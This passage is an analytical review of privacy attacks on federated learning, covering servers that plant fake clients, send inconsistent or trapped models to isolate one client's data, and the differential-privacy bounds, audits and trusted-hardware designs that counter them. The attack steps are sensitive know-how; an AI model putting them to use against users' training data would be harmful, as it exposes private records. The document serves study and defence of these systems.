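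With trap weights, several neurons often isolate the same record. In a batch of 100 images, up to 70 of the 1,000 neurons isolated the same image. The noise in each copy is independent, so the server can average $k$ copies to reduce it by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$. Sixteen copies would reduce the error of 0.2 to about 0.05, and 70 copies to about 0.024.

The copies aren't labeled by the image they show. Boenisch and colleagues discard the noisiest copies, group the rest with a standard clustering method, and average each group. This worked best with at least twice as many groups as images in the batch. Copies that mix a few images can still contribute to an average if one image dominates.

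Noise is easier to remove from text because the server has the model's dictionary of token embeddings. The attack recovers a token's noisy embedding and replaces it with the closest one in the dictionary. If the noise is small compared with the distance between embeddings, the replacement removes it completely. Boenisch and colleagues recovered film reviews, emails and text messages this way, although recovery of text messages fell faster as the noise grew. The attack also failed on some texts that the model already classified correctly, because their gradients were close to zero.

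The server can also exploit clipping, because clipping limits the length of a whole layer's gradient, but the server reads the records from individual neurons. If a gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, each neuron's share has a length of about 0.03. Concentrating the same gradient in 100 neurons raises each share to 0.1, while the noise stays the same.

To get this concentration, Boenisch and colleagues add an output class that never occurs in the data and connect it strongly to only 10% of the first-layer neurons. The model wrongly predicts this class, and the error produces large gradients in those neurons. They then yield the clear images from the ten-client test, while most of the other neurons yield only noise. The researchers demonstrated this only on a network with two fully connected layers.

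### Rounds with some honest clients

An operator may not be able to fill every place in a round with clients it controls. Boenisch and colleagues tested rounds of 50 clients, each with 20 CIFAR-10 images, and varied how many clients were honest.

| Honest clients, including the target | Share of the target's records recovered separately | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867 | 0.015 |
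| 5 | 0.633 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.250 | 0.008 |
| 30 | 0.133 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.007 |

The paper's text gives 95% for the first row, but the table gives 0.867, which is the safer number. The 95% is also the paper's figure for handwritten digits in another test. All the shares are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each row is based on only three batches of 20 images.

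A record counted as "recovered separately" if the server could separate it from the others, even if nobody could recognise it. The signal-to-noise ratios show that, on average, noise dominated the extracted copies. The table is therefore better evidence of how well honest clients hide the target than of the quality of the recovered pictures.

A server that also misreports which clients have dropped out needs far fewer fake clients. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lotto* how this defeats the rule that clients reveal either the pairwise masks or the private mask, never both. The server tells one group of honest clients that the target has dropped out and another group that it hasn't. Each group releases a different set of shares, and the fake clients supply the shares still missing from both.

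If the round has $s$ clients and rebuilding a secret takes $t$ shares, this works once the server has at least $2t - s$ fake clients. With 50 clients and a threshold of 34, it needs 18 fakes. Each of the two groups then needs 16 honest clients, which uses all 32 in the round. The server can remove all the masks from the target's update and read it, and the update again contains only the target's own noise.

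Even below that number, fake clients weaken distributed noise because they don't add their shares of the noise. Jiang and colleagues simulated 50 rounds of training with 70 clients per round and a planned $\varepsilon$ of 6. With 40% of the clients dishonest, the actual $\varepsilon$ was 11.8.

### Who could run the attack

The attacker needs to create fake clients and choose who takes part in a round. Changing the model isn't always necessary, but it greatly increases how much data the server recovers.

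Boenisch and colleagues cite the 189 simulated devices that Google's researchers added to real keyboard training as proof that an operator can create fakes. This is good evidence of that ability, but the simulated devices made up less than 1% of a round of 20,000, and the researchers did not use them to isolate a real phone. Filling every place but the real phone's in such a round would take 19,999 fakes. Boenisch and colleagues expect the cost of obtaining and configuring the devices to limit the attack to those who can afford it.

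They also suggest that a few employees could run the attack without the company's knowledge. They cite research on software development, including a case study of code review at Google, as evidence that two or three people are generally enough to approve a change to a company's code. If those people cooperated, they could misuse the server's control over client selection and the model.

This scenario is plausible, but it isn't a documented incident. The research concerns ordinary code changes, not access to a federated learning service. Google has said that sensitive actions in its training service need approval from more than one person. That rule stops an employee acting alone, but two who cooperate could get around it unless the approvers are independent and somebody later checks what they approved.

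### Sending clients different models

The server can also isolate a target even when all the clients are real, by sending the target a normal model and every other client a model that produces no gradient (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021, *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*).

If the server sets a ReLU layer's weights to zero and its biases to a negative number, no neuron in that layer ever fires, and the gradients are zero for any data. Clients that receive this model compute their updates honestly and send zeros, so the sum is again the target's update. Under FedAvg, these clients instead return the parameters they received, which the server knows and can subtract from the sum.

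This attack works with any number of clients and needs no fake ones. The target sees nothing unusual because its own model is normal. The other clients could easily notice that all their gradients are zero. If they left the round, too few clients would remain for secure aggregation to finish, and the target would be safe.

Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a less obvious version that tests whether the target has a particular photo. The server trains the target's model so that one internal value becomes positive for that photo and stays negative for others. In everyone else's model, the server disables only the two parameters linked to that value, about 0.0007% of the network. If the sum has a non-zero gradient for those two parameters, the target's batch probably contained the photo.

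On a 20-layer image network, the test never missed the photo when it was present. Its accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and stayed above 96% in the worst case. The false alarms came from similar-looking images. The server needs other images to train the detector, but they can come from a different collection than the clients' images. For example, a detector trained on one set of small photos worked against clients that held another set.

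Distributed noise protects the target better here than against fake clients because, as Boenisch and colleagues point out, real clients add their noise even when their gradients are zero. With 100 clients and $\sigma = 1$, the sum still has its full noise and $\varepsilon$ stays at 4.4, compared with 91 when the other clients are fake. But anything the server can recover despite the noise must have come from the target, so the target is no longer anonymous within the round.

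### Keeping every client's images apart

Isolating one client at a time is slow. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) attacks all the clients in a round at once. The server adds a module to the front of the network, made up of a convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers. The convolutional layer has a separate set of output channels for each client. Client 1's model passes its images through the first set and leaves the rest at zero, client 2's model uses the second set, and so on.

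The weights attached to an unused channel get no gradient. If three clients each use a different channel, their updates to the channels' weights look like $(g_1, 0, 0)$, $(0, g_2, 0)$ and $(0, 0, g_3)$, and the sum is $(g_1, g_2, g_3)$. Adding the updates doesn't hide the individual gradients, because each one is in a different place. The server can also tell which client each image came from.

Within each client's part, the server separates images by brightness, using the same kind of bins as Fowl and colleagues' attack. Normally it would divide by a bias gradient to get the pixel values, but the clients share the biases, so the sum mixes their bias gradients. Zhao and colleagues instead scale each image so that its brightest pixel equals 1. An image whose brightest pixel was 0.78 comes out too bright but otherwise correct.

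The test used 100 clients, each training on 64 images for five local epochs under FedAvg. In one round, the server recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 CIFAR-100 images, or 83%. It recovered 81% of the images from Tiny ImageNet and 77% of the handwritten digits. The best earlier combination of methods recovered about 50 images, all from one client.

LOKI usually recovers more images under FedAvg than under FedSGD because it exploits FedAvg's local training steps. The server sets each neuron's weights so that the first image to activate the neuron changes them sharply, which stops later images from activating it. If two images that would activate the same neuron fall in different training steps, the server still recovers the first one intact.

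The module is large, adding about 79 million parameters for 100 clients with small colour images, or more than 300 megabytes at standard precision. Zhao and colleagues note that about 98% of these parameters are zero, so the server could compress them. They also note that the server could hide the module deeper in some networks.

The attack also works when the server sends every client the same model. The server then needs a module about twice as large and can't match each image to its client, but it recovers only slightly fewer images.

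Noise added by honest clients helps against LOKI. In a test on one client, only noise with a standard deviation of 5 stopped all recognisable reconstructions, and Zhao and colleagues say that this much noise would ruin the model's accuracy. But 10,000 real clients would together produce that much noise if each added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.05.

### Inference from an honest sum

A passive server can also learn something from an ordinary sum. Ngo and colleagues treat the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target's update, and ask how well the server can tell which of two possible updates the target sent.

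Suppose the two candidates differ by 1 in every entry, and the other clients' updates add independent variation with a standard deviation of 10 to each entry. If the updates have only one entry, a test with a false-alarm rate of 1% detects the second candidate 1.3% of the time. With 1,000 entries, the detection rate rises to 80%, because each entry adds a little evidence. With 10,000 entries, the test almost never fails. A real model has many more parameters, but their values are correlated, so each adds less evidence than an independent entry would.

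In experiments with census records and handwritten digits, Ngo and colleagues found that both kinds of error could be small after a single round. They conclude that secure aggregation should not be the only protection.

This is a sound argument against treating the sum as a formal guarantee, but it is weaker evidence of a practical attack. The server has to know both candidate updates exactly and have samples that show how the other clients' updates vary. To calculate what a hospital would send with and without one patient's record, it would need the hospital's other records too. Ngo and colleagues also choose the pair of updates that should be easiest to tell apart.

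A server that watches many rounds can use changes in who takes part to link information in the summed updates to individual clients. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, a 2023 paper, does this by calculating simple linear scores from each round's sum and working out each client's contribution. Suppose the scores are 1.0 when clients A and B take part, 0.1 for B and C, and 1.1 for A and C. Solving the three equations gives 1.0 for A, 0 for B and 0.1 for C, so A probably has the record the server is looking for. Real scores are noisy and change as the model trains, so the server needs more than three rounds.

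The equations have no unique solution if every client takes part in every round. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on this in a consortium of pharmaceutical companies. A member might learn that some company trained on a certain compound, but it can't tell which one as long as all of them join every round.

### What each remedy stops

No single one of the cheaper remedies covers all these attacks.

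| Attack | Check that everyone has the same model | Verify clients and select them independently | Full local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clients | No effect | Prevents most cases | Limits what the server learns |
| Different models for different clients | Prevents it | No direct effect | Limits what the server learns, but not whose data it is |
| LOKI with one shared model | No effect | No effect | Limits what the server learns |
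| Inference from an honest sum | No effect | No effect | Limits what the server learns |

Clients can check that they all received the same model by signing a short code computed from their copy and comparing it with everyone else's. The signatures prevent the server, which relays all messages, from replacing the codes. This check sometimes requires an extra exchange of messages in a round, and phones may disconnect before it finishes.

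Pasquini and colleagues propose a check with less overhead that builds the comparison into secure aggregation. Each client in a pair calculates their mask from the pair's shared secret and the model that client received. If the models match, client 1 might add 31 and client 2 subtract 31, as usual. If they differ, client 1 might add 31 while client 2 subtracts 77, so the masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless sum.

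Neither check works in asynchronous training, where clients train different versions of the model by design. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* still lists inconsistent models as a threat and recommends checking that clients received the same model.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that a trusted registry holds every client's public key, since otherwise a server could invent clients. Boenisch and colleagues object that a dishonest server could register fake clients before training starts, and Suliman and Leith raise a similar objection about Google. A registry can show that a key belongs to a registered client, but this helps only if someone outside the operator's control has checked that a real person or institution is behind that client.

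That is feasible for a consortium of hospitals or drug companies, which know one another and can sign contracts, but much harder for millions of phones. Checking that clients behave correctly is no substitute, because a fake client could train on invented data, add the right amount of noise and prove that it did both. The server would still know the fake client's gradient and noise, and could subtract them.

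**Independent selection.** In Lotto, a system by Jiang and colleagues, the clients decide who takes part. Each client uses its secret key and the round number to calculate a random number and a proof that it did so correctly. It joins only if the number is below a limit. The participants check one another's proofs and sign the final list.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 clients are fake and a round has 100 places. A server that chooses clients freely can fill 99 places with fakes, but with random selection it gets about one on average. Lotto initially selects up to 30% more clients than it needs, so that enough are available. A dishonest server could use this margin to drop only honest clients, but it would still average only about 1.3 fakes per round. It also can't decide when a particular target takes part.

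Lotto lengthened each round by less than 10% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Its main drawback is that it needs a key registry that clients can reach without going through the server. Random selection keeps the share of fake clients in a round close to their share of the population, so it can't help if the population is mostly fake, and the system has to verify clients' identities to prevent that. An operator that registered a million fakes alongside 100,000 real phones would still control about 91% of the places in an average round.

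**Local noise.** If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, it doesn't matter whether the others are fake. With $c = 1$ and noise of standard deviation 1, the target's $\varepsilon$ for that round is 4.4, whatever the server does with the model or the other clients. But with 100 clients, the sum has ten times as much noise as under distributed noise, and in Boenisch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy fell as the total noise increased.

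Boenisch and colleagues would prefer a cryptographic protocol that adds sufficient noise during aggregation without relying on the server or the other clients. In 2023 they knew of none and expected one to be impractical for updates with so many entries. They advise people to take part only if they trust the server or can add enough noise themselves. Phone users can rarely add their own noise, because the operator usually writes the app that would add it.

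## What noise guarantees against an attacker who knows almost everything

How much noise a client needs depends on what the attacker already knows, which the client cannot find out. Differential privacy therefore assumes an attacker who knows almost everything. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) called this attacker the informed adversary, who knows the training algorithm, the starting model and every training record except one, and who tries to learn about the missing record from the noisy result.

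Few real attackers know almost everything, but an insider can come close. A server that adds fake clients to a round until only one client is real knows every contribution except that client's.

### Why the definition assumes so much

Assuming that the attacker has every record but one saves the designer from having to guess what attackers know, a guess that could go out of date whenever somebody leaked a related dataset. It also means that anything new the attacker learns about the missing record must come from the training result. Attackers who know less can't do better, because the informed attacker could always ignore some of what it knows.

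*Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy* (2023) stresses that the only thing this attacker doesn't know is the exact noise. Suppose the other clients' updates sum to 12.0 in one entry, and the target's update would add 0.5. Without noise, the attacker sees either 12.0 or 12.5 and knows whether the target took part. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, it might see 12.3. That value is only about 11% more likely if the target took part than if it didn't, so the attacker has learned very little.

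### Limits on detecting a record

Let $D$ be the data with the target's record and $D'$ the data without it. An attacker who wants to detect the record must decide which results count as evidence that it was there. Call this set of results $S$. The detection rate $d$ is then the probability that training on $D$ gives a result in $S$, and the false-alarm rate $f$ is the same probability for $D'$. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

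$$d \le e^{\varepsilon} f + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attacker can detect the record at most 2.7% of the time, plus $\delta$, which is usually tiny. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the formula sets no limit at that false-alarm rate. The definition also holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped, but the resulting limit is still 99.97%.

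An $\varepsilon$ of 8 still restricts attackers who need a low false-alarm rate. Suppose an attacker searches a million candidates for 100 members and accepts one false alarm per 100,000 non-members. The attacker can then detect at most 3% of the members, which means flagging, on average, at most three members and about ten non-members.

For a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the same inequalities limit the attacker's accuracy to

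$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}$$

again leaving out $\delta$. This is 73% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.97% for $\varepsilon = 8$.

If $D$ and $D'$ differ by one scan rather than one patient, the overall $\varepsilon$ for a patient with five scans in the data is five times the stated value.

### Limits on reconstructing a record

To reconstruct a record, the attacker has to pick it out of many possibilities, so the same noise gives more protection. Suppose the missing record is equally likely to be any of $n$ candidates. Let $p_z$ be the probability that the attacker names candidate $z$ when the target's record took no part in training. These probabilities add up to at most 1. Under pure differential privacy, where $\delta = 0$, training on $z$ can raise the probability of naming it to at most $e^{\varepsilon} p_z$. Averaging over all the candidates gives

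$$P(\text{correct}) \le \frac{1}{n} \sum_z e^{\varepsilon} p_z \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{n}$$

With a million candidates and $\varepsilon = 8$, the attacker's chance of being right rises from one in a million to at most 0.3%.

This protection depends on how much the attacker has left to guess. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants only the four digits on the number plate in a photo of a car. There are 10,000 possible plates, so at $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit on the attacker's chance of guessing correctly is 30%. At the same $\varepsilon$, the formula sets no limit for an attacker who has narrowed the plate down to ten possibilities.

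Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, derive limits for discrete data from Fano's inequality, which relates errors in guessing to the information available. They too find that noise can prevent reconstruction at fairly large values of $\varepsilon$.

### Tighter limits and an attack that almost reaches them

The value of $\varepsilon$ is only a summary of the noise. Hayes and colleagues get tighter limits by working directly with the noise in DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy. DP-SGD applies the usual sampling, clipping and noise to the gradients of single records at each step. If every record takes part in every step, the limit on the attacker's success simplifies to

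$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the chance of success without seeing the result, $T$ is the number of steps, $\sigma$ is the noise relative to the clipping limit, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The formula also applies to detection, with $\kappa$ as the false-alarm rate. For $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ is about 1.67, which gives the last column below.

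| Attacker's aim | Success by guessing | Limit from $\varepsilon = 8$ alone | Limit from the actual noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a member with 1% false alarms | 1% | None | 25% |
| Pick the right record out of ten | 10% | None | 65% |
| Recover four digits | 0.01% | 30% | 2.0% |
| Pick the right record out of a million | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

To find out whether these limits are too cautious, Hayes and colleagues built an attack for an informed attacker who sees the noisy gradient at every step and has a list of candidates:

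1. Subtract the gradients of all the known records from each noisy gradient.
2. Compute the clipped gradient that each candidate would have produced at that step.
3. Multiply it entry by entry with what remains of the noisy gradient, and add up the products.
4. Sum these scores over all the steps and choose the candidate with the highest total.

Suppose every gradient has length 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and training takes 100 steps. The right candidate's total averages 100, and a candidate whose gradients point in unrelated directions averages 0. But the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 100, so a wrong candidate often has the highest total.

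With ten candidates, the attack came very close to the limit on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 10 and 100, so a cleverer attack could gain little in these settings. The model's accuracy at those values was 62%, 89% and 91%, compared with 94% without noise. The gap between the attack and the limit widened with more candidates and weaker noise, but was still fairly small for $\varepsilon$ below 10 with up to 1,024 candidates.

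Hayes and colleagues also found that two training runs with the same $\varepsilon$ can protect records differently. They calculated upper limits on the attack's success rate for $\varepsilon = 4$, ten candidates and 100 steps. When each step used 1% of the records, the limit was about 20% and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each step used 99%, the limit was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. If an operator publishes only $\varepsilon$, clients lack information they need to judge the risk.

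Without a list of candidates, an attacker who saw the noisy gradients of every step outperformed one who saw only the finished model by orders of magnitude at large $\varepsilon$. The gradient attack began to work well at $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack on the finished model failed at every reasonable noise setting. The formal guarantee is the same for both attackers, so it doesn't measure how much an insider gains from seeing every step.

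*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives operators a procedure for applying limits of this kind. The procedure uses the sampling rate and noise of every training run on the same data to calculate a lower bound on the reconstruction error. An operator can also choose the minimum error it wants to guarantee and calculate the noise needed.

### Attackers who know less

Noise strong enough to stop the informed attacker can ruin a model, and some researchers think the assumption behind it is too pessimistic. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, compared three attackers:

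- The worst-case attacker has the target image itself and only needs to match it to the gradient.
- The relaxed attacker can't use the target image. It has a reconstruction method that either works perfectly or fails, and it only has to decide whether the result is real.
- The realistic attacker knows the size of the images but nothing about their contents. It can still change the model and the training settings, as a dishonest server could.

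They calculated limits for the worst-case and relaxed attackers, and ran an actual attack for the realistic one. The table shows results for RadImageNet, which has more than 1.3 million medical scans, and HAM10000, which has 10,000 photos of skin lesions. The model's score is a correlation coefficient, where 0% means random predictions and 100% means perfect ones.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Model's score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
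|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | 32 | 70.0% | 13.2% | 4.0% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | $10^{12}$ | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| RadImageNet | No noise | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | 20 | 42.8% | 22.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | $10^{9}$ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| HAM10000 | No noise | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

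Even an $\varepsilon$ of a trillion, which guarantees nothing, stopped the realistic attack and reduced performance by only one percentage point. The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters most for small datasets. On a dataset of 131 liver scans, a model trained with $\varepsilon = 20$ was almost useless at outlining tumours, scoring 5.6%. With $\varepsilon = 10^9$ it scored 29.7%, about the same as without noise. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

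That conclusion is well supported, because a little noise does almost no harm to the model and disrupts attacks that rely on exact gradients. The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence of safety. Ziller and colleagues counted a reconstruction as successful only if its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original exceeded 80%, but Valadi and colleagues' results showed that recognisable pictures can score far lower. The zeros also come from one strong attack, and a later attack may do better.

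Ziller and colleagues also argue that membership inference has little practical relevance because the attacker must already have the record. This argument is less convincing, since the employer in Truex and colleagues' example already had the applicant's record and still learned something harmful.

Small changes in the attacker's knowledge can also matter when the noise is strong. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) considers an attacker who has to estimate something that the worst-case attacker knows exactly. In its main example, this lowers the effective $\varepsilon$ from 0.95 to 0.37 at the same $\delta$. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper bound on the detection rate falls from 2.6% to 1.4%. *Optimal Privacy Guarantees for a Relaxed Threat Model* (2023), by Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, also considers attackers weaker than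 the one in the standard definition of differential privacy.

Part of the gap between the privacy loss that guarantees allow and the loss that attacks demonstrate comes from loose mathematical bounds. *That which we call private* (2019) points out that a better analysis can give the same trained model a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and that the real privacy loss may be many orders of magnitude below the guarantee.

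Weakening the definition itself is riskier. *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2022) studies two looser definitions, IDP and BDP, whose standard methods allow reconstruction at any $\varepsilon$, however small. With these methods, an attacker can use a tiny part of the privacy budget to learn whether an answer contains noise, which is enough to start reconstructing the data.

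### Why guarantees outlast attacks

The main argument for the pessimistic assumption is that a mathematical limit still holds as attacks improve. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) calls defending against each attack separately "endless and ad hoc". In federated learning, for example, noise that defeated DAGER on text failed against TIGER two years later. A server can also store today's updates and attack them with whatever method exists in ten years, when the client can no longer add noise to them.

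An attacker can also extract more by planting data traps in the starting model. Feng and Tramèr found that this can bring leakage close to the theoretical limit, even when training adds noise.

A guarantee with $\varepsilon = 10^{12}$ still sets no useful limit. Hospitals that train this way rely on evidence about current attacks, just as they would with rounding or any other informal defence. That evidence may be good enough for a model that would otherwise be trained without noise, but the hospitals shouldn't present it to patients as a mathematical guarantee.

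### Reconstructing photos despite local noise

Some attacks appear to break differential privacy at much smaller values of $\varepsilon$. You, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough*, reconstructed photos from clients that clipped their gradients and added their own noise, with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 10. The attacker is a server that designs the model and sees one client's noisy update from one round. It adds several components to the model:

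- A layer in which each photo affects the weights of only one neuron. In earlier attacks, each photo affected many neurons, which made the gradient so long that clipping removed most of the useful signal.
- An image-segmentation network that blacks out the background, so that the gradient has to carry fewer pixels.
- Hundreds of copies of each bias, whose gradients are identical except for the noise. Averaging 500 copies reduces the noise by a factor of about 22.
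- Weights whose true gradient is always zero. Whatever the server receives for them is pure noise, so it can measure the noise level and remove small values from the blacked-out background.

For batches of 16 ImageNet photos, the reconstructions scored an average of 0.836 for similarity to the originals with their backgrounds removed. The attacks by Fowl and colleagues and by Boenisch and colleagues scored about 0.2, no better than random images. Most of the new reconstructions showed the main subject, though a few showed nothing recognisable.

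With $\varepsilon = 10$ and the experiments' $\delta = 0.01$, an attacker choosing among a million equally likely photos could be right at most about 3% of the time. The attack recovered recognisable subjects from most of a batch, which would contradict the theory if the true $\varepsilon$ were 10. This suggests that the clients added too little noise for the stated guarantee.

The paper's settings confirm this. You and colleagues calculate the noise as

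$$\sigma = \frac{2cC}{m\varepsilon} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 10}{1{,}000 \times 10} = 0.002$$

where $C$ is the clipping limit, $m$ the number of records the client holds, and $c$ a constant. Dividing by $m$ makes sense if the client clips 1,000 gradients one by one and averages them, because each record can then shift the average only slightly. But the client in this attack clips the gradient of a whole batch, which can have a length of up to 10. Hiding an update of that length with $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 0.01$ takes noise of about 3.5, more than 1,700 times as much as the client added. With noise of 0.002, the true $\varepsilon$ for the update is above 12 million.

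The attack is therefore consistent with the theory, but it reveals a practical danger. You et al. took the noise formula from published federated learning systems, and a client that used it with batch clipping would appear to have $\varepsilon = 10$ but would have almost no protection. You et al. also acknowledge that combining secure aggregation with local noise would defend against their attack.

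### Detecting records despite local noise

*Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which an active server tests whether one client has a particular image. Each client uses an existing network to turn each image into a list of 512 numbers, adds noise to these lists, and trains on the noisy versions.

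The server knows the method and strength of the noise, so it can make its own noisy copies of the target image. It trains one neuron in the second layer to fire for these copies and stay off for other images, then puts the neuron into the model. After one round, the server checks the neuron's gradient in the client's update, and if the gradient isn't zero, it concludes that the client has the image.

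Without noise, the server was right almost every time. The table compares the server's accuracy under noise with the highest accuracy any attack could reach, calculated with the formula for equal numbers of members and non-members.

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy of the attack | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | At least 58% (ImageNet), 62% (CIFAR-10) and 67% (CelebA, photos of faces) | 95% at $\varepsilon = 3$, 98% at $\varepsilon = 4$ |
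| 5 and above | At least 77% | 99.3% at $\varepsilon = 5$ |
| 9 and above | About 99% | 99.99% at $\varepsilon = 9$ |

The attack stays below the limit throughout, so it doesn't contradict the theory either. An $\varepsilon$ of 5 guarantees little protection against this kind of test. More seriously, the models were useful only at about $\varepsilon = 5$ and above, and the noise at 1 or 2 badly damaged them, so clients in these experiments couldn't have both a useful model and a meaningful guarantee.

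The accuracy figures may overstate how useful the attack is with a long list of candidates. The attack was better at recognising members than at ruling out non-members, and on ImageNet it correctly ruled out no more than half of the non-members when $\varepsilon$ was 4 or less. At that rate, if few candidates were members, most of those it identified as members would be non-members.

Nguyen and colleagues also say that noise on the gradients wouldn't necessarily stop the server, because the server could average it away over many rounds. A correct calculation of $\varepsilon$ accounts for this. If a client adds noise equal to the clipping limit, the guarantee at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ weakens from $\varepsilon = 4.4$ after one round to about 92 after 100 rounds.

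### Audits that plant test clients

You and colleagues' attack shows why operators need to check a stated $\varepsilon$ by experiment. An audit uses the limit on detection in reverse. If an attack achieves detection rate $d$ with false-alarm rate $f$, then

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{d - \delta}{f}$$

Suppose an auditor adds some test records to the training data and keeps others out, then runs an attack that correctly identifies half of the added records while wrongly flagging 1% of those left out. Ignoring $\delta$, the true $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. If the operator had claimed $\varepsilon = 1$, either the calculation or the software would be wrong.

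Counting errors requires many test records. If the auditor tests 1,000 non-members and gets no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Even if the attack found every member, the auditor could then conclude only that $\varepsilon$ is at least about 5.8. Repeating the whole training run for each test would also take far too much computation for a large federation.

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) designed an audit for federated learning that needs only one training run. The operator adds test clients, each of which sends an update in a random direction. In a model with millions of parameters, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the operator can add many test clients without their updates interfering with one another. After training, the auditor measures how closely the model's parameters line up with each test client's direction and compares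 the results with random directions that no client sent.

Suppose the scores for unused directions average 0, those for planted directions average 0.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the difference corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 2 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Using the curve lets the auditor estimate values of $\varepsilon$ that simple counting couldn't establish, but it doesn't prove that $\varepsilon$ is at least that large.

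Later in 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed another method that uses a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each test record to decide whether to include it, then guesses the flips from the trained model. Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1 + e^{\varepsilon})$. If 90% of a very large number of guesses are right, $\varepsilon$ is at least about 2.2.

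An audit's result depends on what the auditor sees. According to Hayes and colleagues, *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) found that attacks can reach the theoretical $\varepsilon$ when the attacker sees the noisy gradient at every step. Someone with only the finished model may learn much less. An audit of the finished model is therefore weak evidence of what an engineer who can open every intermediate version could learn.

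A high estimate can expose a mistake, but a low one doesn't prove the system is safe, because a better attack might find more. Clients also have to trust whoever runs the audit. An operator that controls the noise can add it during the audit and leave it out afterwards.

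## Google's 2026 system and the operator it does not trust

Most defences against a dishonest server fail for phones because users can't see what the server does and rarely control the app that would protect them. Google's latest system tries to solve this by letting phones, and anyone else, check which programs can process the data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which already trains models for Gboard. Google Research announced it on 2 October 2026 in a post with the same title.

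Phones in this system no longer compute gradients. They encrypt their training data and upload it, and only published programs running on isolated hardware can decrypt it. The system would not meet the original definition of federated learning, which requires records to stay on the device. Google's *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a definition based on whether clients control what happens to their data rather than where computation happens. The paper also listed verifying the server's differential privacy as an open problem, which the new system is designed to address.

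### Hardware that identifies its own software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrator. Google uses AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which isolate a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts everything the program writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets ciphertext.

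Isolation alone wouldn't help a phone user, since the operator could put a program that leaks data inside the TEE. Attestation deals with this:

1. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified.
3. The phone, or another computer, checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
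4. If they match, it sets up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

Meta's analytics system works this way too. According to *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the signed statement also contains a hash of the program's settings, because the right program with the wrong settings could still leak data.

A hash identifies a program but doesn't reveal what the program does. Google therefore publishes the source code in a form that always compiles to the same file. Anyone can compile the code, hash the resulting file and compare that hash with the attested one.

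### From the phone to the training program

Training may start days after the upload, so a phone can't attest the machines that will train the model. Instead, it attests a key service, which runs in TEEs and later checks those machines for the phone. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes this service, which Google first used for statistics.

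Each upload has an access policy that lists the programs that may ever process it. For training, the policy contains the full text of a Python program and the hashes of the software that runs it. Google records the policy and the key service's software in a transparency log, a public record from which entries can't be removed unnoticed.

1. The phone fetches an encryption key and checks that it comes from a key service whose software is in the log.
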